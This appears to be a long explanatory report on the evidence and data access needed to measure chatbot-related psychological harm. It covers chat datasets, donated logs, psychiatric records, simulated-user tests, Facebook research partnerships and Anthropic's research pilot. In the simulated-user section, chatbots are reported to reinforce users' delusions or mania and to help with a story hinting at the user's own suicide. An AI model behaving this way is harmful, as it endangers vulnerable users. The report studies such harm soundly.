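Buck and Maheux relied on people's own reports of how often they chatted. Studies of older media suggest that such reports are inaccurate. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (2021), Parry and colleagues combined studies that compared people's reports of their use of phones, social media or other digital media with automatic records of it. Reported use had a correlation of about 0.38 with recorded use, and questionnaires on "problematic" use had a correlation of only about 0.25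 with it.

A correlation of 0.38 means that self-reports account for about 14% of the variation in actual use (0.38 squared). It also hides real effects. If the errors are random, the correlation a survey finds between use and harm is roughly the true correlation multiplied by 0.38:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × 0.38

Random errors in people's estimates of their chatbot use could make a true correlation of 0.30 between use and distress appear as 0.11, and researchers would then need about seven times as many participants to detect it. Errors that aren't random are a worse problem, because people who feel bad about their chatbot use may overestimate it, which would produce a correlation where none exists.

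There is less evidence specific to AI. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes research by Bick and colleagues, who compared the tasks workers say they use AI for with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft and found a correlation of about 0.1. Workers' memories may not be the only cause of the low correlation, since the logs showed no use for one category of work that covers 43% of workers. Logs give accurate times and message counts, but someone still has to decide what each conversation was about.

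### Public collections of chats

Researchers can study actual conversations in several public collections, the largest of which is WildChat. Its creators put chatbots running OpenAI's models on the website Hugging Face and let people use them for free in exchange for permission to record the chats. The current release covers spring 2023 to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) explains that WildChat includes each conversation's text, time, model and country, along with a code derived from the user's internet address.

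This is enough to study what people ask and how models reply, but not to follow one person. A whole household or university can share an internet address, and one person's address can change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chats change over time, used the coded addresses as the closest available substitute for users. Its cleaned data had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of 1.4 per address.

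The cleaning is a particular problem for research on harm. To exclude shared networks, the study removed every address with more than 161 conversations, along with those linked to more than three countries, states or languages. This removed about 3,100 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but about a fifth of the conversations. Many of those conversations were probably automated. But the 19 people with delusional spirals in the study of chat logs described earlier averaged 250 conversations each, and the filter would have removed someone with that many. Some versions of WildChat also leave out conversations flagged as toxic, which may include some about violence or self-harm.

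The collection's users may also be unusual, since they had found a site for AI developers and agreed to be recorded. People who confide in a chatbot every night would be more likely to use an app that remembers them.

Other collections have different gaps. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from the summer of 2023, mostly from a site where visitors compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats these conversations as test sessions and finds that hostile and explicit prompts are concentrated near the start. The English conversations average fewer than two exchanges.

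*ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that users had already made public through share links. It argues that people who agree beforehand to be recorded may type different things. Using shared conversations avoids that bias but adds another, because people share chats that they find funny, useful or alarming, and few would publish a conversation about wanting to die. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 94,086 ChatGPT conversations and 911 Claude conversations in one release of this collection. Those numbers depend on what people shared and what the collectors could find, so they can't serve as denominators for comparing the two chatbots.

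### Histories that users donate

Data donation gives researchers a person's whole chat history together with their answers to questions, which public collections lack. Many chatbots let users download their conversations, and users can then pass the file to researchers. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, in many cases in machine-readable form, so a company can't refuse a request just because it dislikes the study. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*, an early argument for the method from researchers at New York University, pointed out that OpenAI's terms at the time also gave users ownership of what they typed and what ChatGPT replied.

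The same article acknowledges the main weakness, which is that people willing to donate may be unusual in ways that nobody can measure and therefore correct for. It adds that every extra step, such as finding and downloading a file, makes the sample worse, and that recording chats directly from phones is close to impossible. It recommends that companies make donation easier, for example by offering simple downloads of a user's history.

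Researchers can study chats that users donate, but many may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study, and kept 145 after removing very short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Those 145 included 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. Donors also chose which chats to give, so they could have left out embarrassing or frightening ones.

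A much larger effort avoids some of these problems. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about one per person per week. Roughly one in ten conversations was mainly about health and medicine. With a panel like this, researchers could measure how use varies between people and changes over time, and survey the same people about their health.

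Even this panel is small for studying severe harm. The researchers would expect about three cases a year among 65,689 adults at the rate assumed earlier for hypothetical service A, which was 50 per million users a year. If they found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9 to 130 cases per million.

Also, that interval is valid only if the panel resembles ChatGPT's users in general. Someone who thinks intelligence agencies are reading their messages is unlikely to send a year of them to a university, and a member who becomes paranoid during the study may withdraw. The method works much better for common conditions, such as mild dependence or loneliness.

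### The AI Observatory's sensitive conversations

The AI Observatory, a project led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, formerly of the MIT Media Lab, set out to check the companies' accounts against independent data. According to Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the project combined seven datasets that researchers had already collected with users' consent. The datasets hold 24,521 conversations between 5,000 people and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. In 2026 the project reported that these conversations contained more sensitive content than the companies' reports describe.

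One possible explanation is that the companies' reports understate how common sensitive conversations are. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study based on WildChat, observes that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention erotic content, although plenty of other evidence shows that people produce it with chatbots. The companies may have counted it under a broad heading such as content creation. The reports would then contain nothing false, but readers would underestimate the number of sensitive conversations.

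The other explanation is that the datasets cover different people. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) argues that public datasets skew towards casual use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view, but it is plausible, and the effect could be large. Suppose that on every chatbot, 20% of casual conversations and 2% of work conversations contain something sensitive. A research sample that is 70% casual would then show a rate of 14.6%, while a company whose traffic is 30% casual would report 7.4%. The sample's rate would be about twice the company's, even if the company had concealed nothing.

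Differences in dates and definitions also make company reports hard to compare with the Observatory's data. A company report covers recent models, while the Observatory's conversations go back to 2023. The study of 620,699 WildChat conversations showed that changing the definition alone can multiply a figure by 23.

Researchers could narrow this down by using the same classifier to compare conversations on the same topic, with the same model, in the same months. If conversations about relationships still looked more sensitive in the independent sample than in the company's data, the mix of topics would no longer be a good explanation. Researchers can already analyze the independent sample this way, but the company would have to run the classifier on its own conversations or release figures detailed enough to match. Until then, the Observatory's result is a good reason to doubt that company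 reports are complete, but it is a weak basis for estimating how common sensitive conversations are.

The Observatory's sample is poorly suited to studying delusions. It averages five conversations per person and about seven messages per conversation, compared with an average of 82 in the logs of the 19 people who reported delusional spirals.

### What psychiatric notes record

Hospital records are much better evidence of illness than chat logs. In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the electronic notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for mentions of ChatGPT or chatbots. They read the matching notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. Worsening delusions were the most common problem.

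Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is about 0.07%, the same percentage that OpenAI published for psychosis and mania. The match is a coincidence, because the Danish figure is a share of people already in psychiatric care and covers several kinds of harm over multiple years.

A note mentions ChatGPT only if the patient or a relative brings it up, or a clinician asks, and the clinician thinks it worth recording. A patient who says "a friend online" told him he was a prophet won't appear in a search for chatbots. Clinicians have also been more alert to chatbots since the news stories of 2025, so a rise in such notes could reflect better questions rather than more harm. The hospital also doesn't know how much the other patients use chatbots. 38 would be a small number if most of them chat every evening without trouble, but an alarming one if only a few hundred have ever tried it.

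Asking every patient would fix part of this. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) collected information over six months from consecutive patients seeking psychotherapy at a university hospital in Essen, Germany. This method avoids relying on patients who happen to mention the subject, but it still depends on patients' memories and leaves out ill people who never go to a clinic.

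### Testing chatbots with simulated users

The evidence on how chatbots respond is much stronger, because anyone with access to a model can test its responses. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published the largest independent test so far. Its researchers wrote profiles of 157 imaginary users, many deliberately difficult cases involving suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real chats to help make the users realistic. Software simulated these users in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which the team defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

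The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or assisted suicide, but these models still did badly when the danger was less explicit. For example, they helped with a short story whose details suggested that the user was writing about their own suicide.

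Every model was tested with the same users, so the differences can't come from one chatbot attracting more vulnerable people. No study of real conversations can rule that out. The comparison with the past is less reliable because older models are now available only through the developer interface, while most people in 2024 and 2025 used them in apps with different instructions and safeguards.

The simulated users were hard cases by design, and the test can't show whether a conversation leads a real person to stop sleeping or lose a job. A result of 36% therefore doesn't mean that the model harms 36% of its users, or even 36% of those with delusions. How often a chatbot reinforces delusions in practice also depends on how often people bring delusions to it.

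Suppose that in a test, chatbot X reinforces delusions 30% of the time and chatbot Y 10% of the time. If one in 10,000 real conversations with X involves a delusion, and one in 1,000 with Y, then X would reinforce delusions in three of every 100,000 conversations and Y in ten. Y would reinforce delusions more often in use, even though it did better in the test. A companion app with a well-behaved model could easily be in Y's position.

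### Combining the sources

Researchers can combine hospital records with surveys to estimate a rough rate of harm. About 1.4 million people live in the Central Denmark Region. If between a quarter and three quarters of them had used a chatbot, the 38 patients are 36 to 109 per million users. That is probably a minimum for suspected cases, since so many are missing from the notes, but the rate of cases that chatbots caused could be lower, because some of the 38 might have become just as ill without one.

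To estimate the excess of psychosis among chatbot users, researchers could ask every new patient about chatbot use and ask the general public the same question. Imagine a country with 12 million young adults, where hospitals record 3,000 first episodes of psychosis among them each year, and clinicians find that 1,800 of these patients (60%) had been using chatbots. If 6 million young adults used chatbots, the rate of harm would be at most 300 per million users a year, even if chatbots had caused all 1,800 episodes. This limit doesn't count cases that never reached a hospital. The likely excess depends on how common chatbot use is among young adults in general, which researchers can learn only from the survey.

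| Young adults who use chatbots, according to the survey | Cases per million users | Cases per million non-users | Rate ratio | Excess cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 375 | 167 | 2.25 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 600 |
| 60% | 250 | 250 | 1 | 0 |

An error of ten percentage points in the survey is enough to create or remove the entire effect, and surveys of British teenagers have differed by more than 20 points. Asking patients and the public the same plain question about use would reduce the error, but the excess of chatbot users among patients would still include people who turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming ill.

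The calculation also treats all users alike. If the 600 excess cases in the middle row were all among the heaviest 1% of users, 1 in 100 of them would develop psychosis each year because of a chatbot. Researchers would have to identify that 1% from people's own estimates of how long they chat.

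## What happened when researchers sought data from social media companies?

Researchers who study social media faced the same shortage of data years before chatbots became popular. They could read public posts, but they couldn't see how many people had viewed them or how much time the heaviest users spent online. They asked companies for data, collected it from volunteers, used free tools, and ran experiments with company staff. Most of these attempts involved Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. Facebook was wary of researchers partly because an app presented as research had caused the worst privacy scandal in its history.

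### Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic psychologist, built a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". According to a statement by Facebook, the quiz billed itself as "a research app used by psychologists", and about 270,000 people downloaded it. They agreed to share details such as their city and the content they had liked. The app also collected some information about friends whose privacy settings allowed it. Kogan then passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *Investigating Facebook* (Murgia, Criddle and Murphy, 2021) reports that the consultancy had obtained data on some 87 million people, which emerged when the story broke in 2018. That is about 320 people for each download. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

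The app had used Facebook's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request the company's data. In *Why you should care about privacy policy*, a former Facebook data scientist recalls that the approval process for the API had been friendly to researchers, and concludes that such interfaces are open to "nefarious schemes and basic research alike".

The scandal still gives companies a good argument for restricting access. Most of the people affected had never agreed to the data collection, and Facebook paid the $5 billion. A company that shares data carries much of the risk of a researcher misusing it and gains little from successful research.

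### Facebook's shared links

*Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data* (King, 2019) describes how Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, was visiting Facebook to ask for research data when the news broke. Facebook nevertheless agreed later that year to share data through Social Science One, an organisation that King founded with Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Foundations would pay for the research, and Social Science One would choose the researchers. Facebook would have no say in the choice and no right to approve the findings. The first dataset was to cover almost all the public links that people shared and clicked on Facebook.

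King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty. In August 2019, Nelson (2019) relayed the project funders' complaint in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*that the 83 scholars they were supporting had only part of the promised data and that some could not complete their research. An interim dataset covered 32 million links but showed only how often people had shared them publicly. That December, the European advisers and co-chairs of Social Science One protested about "eternal delays and barriers" and called for independent auditors to verify the companies' data.

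Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020, with more than 10 trillion numbers describing 38 million links. Nayak (2020) announced in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media’s impact* that 60 researchers at 30 universities would receive the dataset.

King and Persily say they spent most of the twenty months negotiating over privacy and law, and waiting for Facebook to build systems for sharing data safely. Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and its settlement with the FTC prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that they would not have to pay if a court ruled otherwise. The two sides compromised on totals for each link, with random noise added to hide any one person's actions (differential privacy).

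Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that the noise can make a relationship look weaker, stronger or even reversed unless researchers correct for it. Corrected results are valid but less certain. The noise hardly matters when totals are large. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, traced four years of activity on 1,231 popular news sites and found it negligible. But King and Persily cautioned that the method would also obscure small groups, and people who develop delusions while using a chatbot are a small group.

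Even without the noise, the dataset would have another gap. It counts views, clicks and shares, but not how many different people were behind them. Fraxanet and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that a small group of very active users had produced the trends they found. Researchers would have the same problem if a chatbot company released figures on billions of messages without the number of users.

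### The missing half of the United States

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left Americans with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users, out of the data it gave researchers. Researchers had been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino with discovering the error, after he noticed that the dataset didn't match Facebook's separate report on its most widely viewed content. Giglietto was one of the advisers who had called for independent auditors in 2019.

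In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) calculated how much the error affected one measure, the share of clicks on Facebook that went to fake news. They compared Facebook's dataset with a representative panel from Nielsen, an audience measurement company.

| Source, December 2018 | Share of clicks on fake news |
|---|---|
| Facebook's dataset, with half of US users missing | 10% |
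| Facebook's dataset after correction | 7% |
| Nielsen panel, counting only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Nielsen panel, counting all links clicked on Facebook | 2.5% |

If the missing users made half of all clicks, about 4% of their clicks went to fake news, compared with 10% for everyone else. The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so a cover-up seems unlikely.

Even the corrected figure was almost three times too high. Facebook had included only links with at least 100 public shares, and people are more likely to publicly share fake news they see than other links they see. Facebook had disclosed this rule, but researchers needed the Nielsen panel to measure how much it distorted the results.

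A chatbot company could make a similar mistake, such as leaving out everyone who uses its phone app. Giglietto could compare two sets of Facebook figures. There is no second set to compare with OpenAI's percentages for psychosis, suicidal planning and attachment, so an error as large as Facebook's could go unnoticed.

### Ads donated by 16,000 volunteers

Researchers at New York University (NYU) asked Facebook's users for data directly. Volunteers installed Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. Facebook already published a library of political ads, but it didn't show how advertisers had targeted them. The researchers combined the two sources on a public website, the Ad Observatory.

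About 16,000 people took part. They saw only a tiny fraction of all the ads on Facebook, but their data helped the researchers check Facebook's ad library. In The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), the lead researcher, Laura Edelson, estimated that Facebook caught about 90% of the political ads that advertisers had failed to declare. This is an outside estimate of a company classifier's sensitivity, one of the figures missing for OpenAI's classifiers. Researchers could try the same with donated chats, but they would need to know which ones the company had flagged, information they could find in the library for ads.

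Facebook objected to the extension in the summer of 2020 and sent a formal letter that October. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) presented Facebook's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, writing that the extension evaded the company's detection systems and collected data about people who had neither installed it nor consented. Edelson answered that these people were advertisers, whose pages are public.

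Clark also said Facebook had acted "in line with" a privacy programme required by its FTC settlement. Two days later Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that he hoped Facebook wasn't using privacy as a pretext.

Facebook left the extension running, which is hard to explain if the extension was the danger. Disabling the accounts cut the researchers off from the ad library and from CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got their data through the project also lost access, according to a statement quoted by Flux (2021).

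The team had turned down Facebook's offer of an official dataset on ad targeting, which the company described as more comprehensive. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, a researcher at Princeton, applied that year for data on election ads and then withdrew. Murgia and colleagues report that his contract would have let Facebook review drafts and remove "confidential information", and that he got no answer when he asked what the phrase meant. Facebook said it would never ask academics to change their findings.

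Some outsiders thought Facebook's caution was reasonable. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, argued that any outside tool can leak data and that the settlement made a leak far more costly for the company. In *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, Tromble (2021) accepts that the risk was real but points out that Facebook took the same risk whenever it gave businesses and developers access to data. In her view, the difference was that independent research could damage the company's reputation and didn't make it any money.

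Researchers who collect donated chats are somewhat less vulnerable to being cut off by a company, because they can use the export files that chatbot companies already provide. But they also need accounts to test the chatbots, and a company could close those accounts, as Facebook did with researchers' accounts on its platform.

### Twitter and CrowdTangle

For years Twitter gave academics free access to its API, which let them collect about 10 million tweets a month. WIRED's *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* counts more than 17,500 papers based on Twitter data since 2020. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter told researchers that free access would end. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) gives the new price for large-scale access as $42,000 a month. Nieman Lab reported that a $100 plan covered only 10,000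 tweets a month.

By that autumn, researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies, according to a survey of 167 researchers cited by The Japan Times (2023). Dang reports that most of those surveyed feared being sued.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) describes the pleas to keep it open. Meta had long complained that the tool's data could be incomplete or misleading. Meta had a point, because CrowdTangle showed how many people reacted to a post but not how many saw it.

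Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) directs researchers to the tool's replacement, the Meta Content Library, which Meta says offers high-quality data and meets strict privacy standards. But a joint investigation described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* found the library less transparent and less accessible than CrowdTangle. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* reports that tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, while only several hundred researchers had been given access to the library. Journalists at commercial newsrooms could apply only if they partnered with a research institution.

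Both companies had withdrawn access they were never obliged to offer, so neither had broken a contract with researchers. Such withdrawals are especially damaging to studies of change over time. To find out whether delusions were becoming more common among chatbot users, researchers would need comparable figures for several years, and the early figures would lose much of their value if the company withdrew access halfway through. CSMaP, a research centre at NYU, told Britain's communications regulator in its *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025) that platforms often share only part of their data or revoke access with minimal notice.

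### Experiments during the 2020 election

In the most ambitious project, 17 outside academics began working with Meta's researchers in 2020 to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They had the final say on how the studies were designed and the results interpreted, and every paper had an outside academic as its lead author.

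The team randomly assigned consenting users to groups. Some saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. Others saw no reshared posts, or fewer posts from like-minded sources, and another group stopped using the platforms. The team surveyed participants several times before and after the election.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. As Fraxanet and colleagues summarize the main result for the time-ordered feed, people used the platform less and may have seen more untrustworthy political content. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the project's independent observer, who wrote that the changes to people's feeds did not reduce political polarization. Removing reshared posts made people less knowledgeable about politics. The papers also found that liberals and conservatives saw largely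 different political news, which Times Higher Education calls "significant ideological segregation".

None of the chatbot trials described earlier comes close to this. In a similar partnership with OpenAI, researchers could change how ChatGPT behaves for people who already talk to it for hours, and then ask them about their well-being.

### Independence by permission

The observer, University of Wisconsin–Madison professor Michael Wagner, sat in on 350 online meetings. Interviewed by Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the research trustworthy but said it should not be a model for future projects. He said the academics had "independence by permission".

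The academics who worked with Meta never had the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test. The same ban on testing new features would rule out some of the most useful chatbot experiments, such as trying a new kind of reminder to take a break.

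The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another team had some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or something worse. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta supplied virtually all the data the academics requested, but this is less reassuring if they didn't know what data existed.

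Meta also had some influence over which results came out first. Its researchers suggested starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. There were good reasons to start there, since experiments are quicker to analyse and give clearer evidence of cause. But as a result, the first headlines were mostly about effects the team hadn't found.

Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, used the experiments' results to defend the company. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* quotes him as saying there was "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Few people had argued that these features were the only cause. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The experiments lasted about three months, at the height of an election campaign, so they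 couldn't show what years of using Facebook do to people.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

A later dispute concerned changes to Facebook's algorithm. Around the election, Facebook introduced emergency "break-glass" measures that changed the feed while the experiment with time-ordered posts was under way. Fraxanet and colleagues cite a 2024 critique by Bagchi and colleagues as showing how such changes can affect the conclusions of otherwise well-designed research.

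Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 10% of the political posts in an algorithmic feed and 8% in a time-ordered feed. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share to 5%, an experiment run while they were in place would find that the algorithm reduces people's exposure to untrustworthy content, even though it normally increases that exposure.

The published result was a surprise. According to Information for Practice, researchers had spent almost a decade gathering evidence that Facebook amplifies misinformation. Supporters and critics of the study continued the argument in letters attached to the paper. The experiment may have fairly compared the two feeds as they were in late 2020, but it may still be a poor guide to the algorithm at other times. The polarization result is less directly affected because it concerns what people thought rather than what the feed contained,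 although a different feed might have influenced them differently.

The shared-links dataset supports the view that timing matters. Fraxanet and colleagues found that the share of news clicks going to low-quality sites varied between about 20% and 30% from 2017 to 2020, with abrupt changes near two known updates to the algorithm. They don't claim that the updates caused the changes, because the second update coincided with the start of the pandemic.

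Munger is more pessimistic. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, he argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies, and that regulators should make companies measure and disclose their own effects. That would bring back the problem of checking the companies' figures. A more modest remedy is a dated record of every change that reaches the people in a study. Chatbot researchers would need one too, since a company can replace a model or add a safety feature during a month-long trial.

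### Instagram's internal surveys

Meanwhile, Meta's own researchers had been studying questions that outsiders could not. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents that included research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. The researchers had asked teenagers whether Instagram made problems in their lives better or worse. According to one slide, which the Wall Street Journal reported that September, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

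Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues. If 40% of girls had such issues, one in three of them would be about 13% of all girls, rather than 33%. A reader who saw only the headline figure could not tell whether it referred to all girls or only to those with body image issues.

The surveys also measured what teenagers believed Instagram was doing to them. A girl might blame the app for unhappiness that began at school, or fail to notice a real effect. Only the company could have compared the answers with records of how long each girl used Instagram and what she saw there. Outsiders had neither the records nor the survey responses, and until the leak most didn't know the research existed.

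Academics who had worked at Meta could not freely publish what they had learned there. Murgia and colleagues found that in at least some contracts Meta claimed ownership of future papers and books that used this knowledge. Meta said its confidentiality language was standard.

OpenAI has described live tests of how its models respond to users in distress, but did not publish the rates. Researchers who negotiate with chatbot companies should therefore ask for the companies' existing studies, including the questions and sample sizes, as well as raw data.

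### How chat data differs

Consent is simpler for chatbot logs than for social media data. One person's social media data includes what their friends posted, liked and wrote to them, which is how 270,000 app downloads exposed the data of 87 million people. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, argues that chat logs avoid this problem because they involve only the user. Her firm advises AI companies, but here she favours more research. The argument is mostly right, though people also tell chatbots about their partners, children and colleagues, who haven't agreed to share anything. Researchers would have to remove those details, but they wouldn't need permission from hundreds of friends.

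Trials are also simpler with chatbots than with social networks. To test a new social network, researchers would have to persuade people's friends to join it. A chatbot works with a single user, so a university can build its own version and test it, as Kirk and colleagues did with their warmer and colder models.

Chats are also far more intimate than most of what people post. Someone might tell a chatbot about an affair, a delusion or a plan for suicide that they have never mentioned to anyone else. Removing the name from such a conversation may not hide who wrote it, and leaking it could do more damage than leaking a list of liked pages. Wagner noticed that Meta was more willing to share totals than to let researchers read what people had written. But to answer many questions about chatbots, such as whether the user or the chatbot first raised a strange belief, a person or program has to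 read the conversation. Companies can therefore make a stronger case for restricting chat logs than Facebook could for its links. That case doesn't extend to counts of users and hours, which don't include anything people said.

Also, nearly all chatbot conversations are private. Twitter's API and CrowdTangle were useful because millions of people posted in public, and when the companies closed these tools, researchers could still try to copy posts from web pages, at some legal risk. The few chats that users publish through share links are a poor sample, so chatbot researchers have much less to fall back on if a company refuses to share data. They can test the chatbots directly, which is an advantage over people who study Facebook, but these tests don't show who uses a chatbot or for how long.

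Voluntary access is therefore unreliable. Persily and Tromble, who both helped run partnerships with Facebook, came to believe that companies would reliably give researchers access only if the law required it. Persily drafted a bill for the US Congress, and the European Union has since created such a requirement for very large platforms in its Digital Services Act.

Researchers would also need a way to check any data a company handed over, whether voluntarily or by law. The Nielsen panel provided such a check for Facebook's links, and a panel of people who donate their chats could do the same for chatbots. If all 65,689 adults in the Rutgers panel used ChatGPT in a given week, OpenAI's percentages imply that about 46 would show signs of psychosis or mania and about 99 would show signs of suicidal planning. The first number could vary by about 13 in either direction by chance. The panel has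 the weaknesses described earlier, but if researchers applied OpenAI's definitions and found 100 people with signs of psychosis or mania instead of 46, they would have good reason to ask the company who was missing from its data.

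## What access have AI companies granted voluntarily?

In August 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a pilot in which outside groups used records of real Claude conversations to study questions they had chosen themselves. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

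The pilot used Clio, the tool Sharma and colleagues used in their study. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Outside researchers write the questions, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user, and receive totals and descriptions but never the conversations. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from the Claude.ai website, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All the conversations date from April and May 2026 and come from people on free or individual paid plans.

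The terms appear in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic chose groups that it already knew and trusted to cope with the rough edges of a pilot. They decided what to ask, Anthropic's staff helped them phrase it, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. The company also paid for the analysis. The groups had about 60 days to study the results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Anthropic could intervene on four grounds:

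- users' privacy
- information that could help people break Claude's usage rules
- Anthropic's confidential information
- the accuracy of the research.

Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method. The agreements explicitly allow researchers to publish findings inconvenient for the company, and Anthropic writes that an unflattering total is "a research result, not a privacy harm". But in its public account, Anthropic doesn't define "confidential information", a phrase that Facebook wouldn't explain to a Princeton researcher in 2021. Anthropic also gives no deadline for its review, so it could in principle delay a paper for months.

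### The released data

Anthropic has released the same outputs that the researchers received. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the dataset has 2,077 rows. Outsiders can at least use it and the researchers' papers to check how Anthropic describes the findings.

Anthropic uses the wrong denominator when it reports that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford paper by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), gives the figure as 56% of the conversations they could assess, which excludes the 34% that contained no task to delegate. The share of all conversations is therefore about 37% (56% of the remaining 66%).

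Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed or edited groups of conversations whose descriptions revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. These groups contained 4.3% of the conversations in Stanford's study, 3.9% in Oxford's and 3.0% in METR's. Anthropic told the researchers which groups it had changed and why, and says it shared most of the other evidence of misuse.

Shao and colleagues describe the removals differently, as fewer than 5% of conversations "that did not comply with their usage policies". The difference would matter for research on harm because people asking for help with self-harm could be missing from the data if Anthropic removed every conversation that broke its rules, whereas most of them would remain if it removed only the tricks for evading safeguards.

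### Oxford's findings on emotional tone

Of the three studies, Oxford's comes closest to measuring psychological harm. In its early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They were more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric, and seemed satisfied when it simply helped. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment also occurred together in much the same pattern as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

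These are associations, so a cheerful user may have prompted the warm replies. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation from the same text, so a chat that reads as friendly could score highly on both. And a user who seems happy and absorbed may be unwell, as when someone is becoming manic.

Nobody knows how accurate the emotional ratings are. Anthropic tested the software mainly on sorting conversations by topic, and warns against citing the accuracy figures from those tests for judgments about a user's emotions or Claude's behaviour. The company also deleted the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

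Errors like this are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations, so the researchers tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. For each question, the Stanford team labelled ten conversations by hand. Claude's answers matched their labels 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote the questions until every answer matched.

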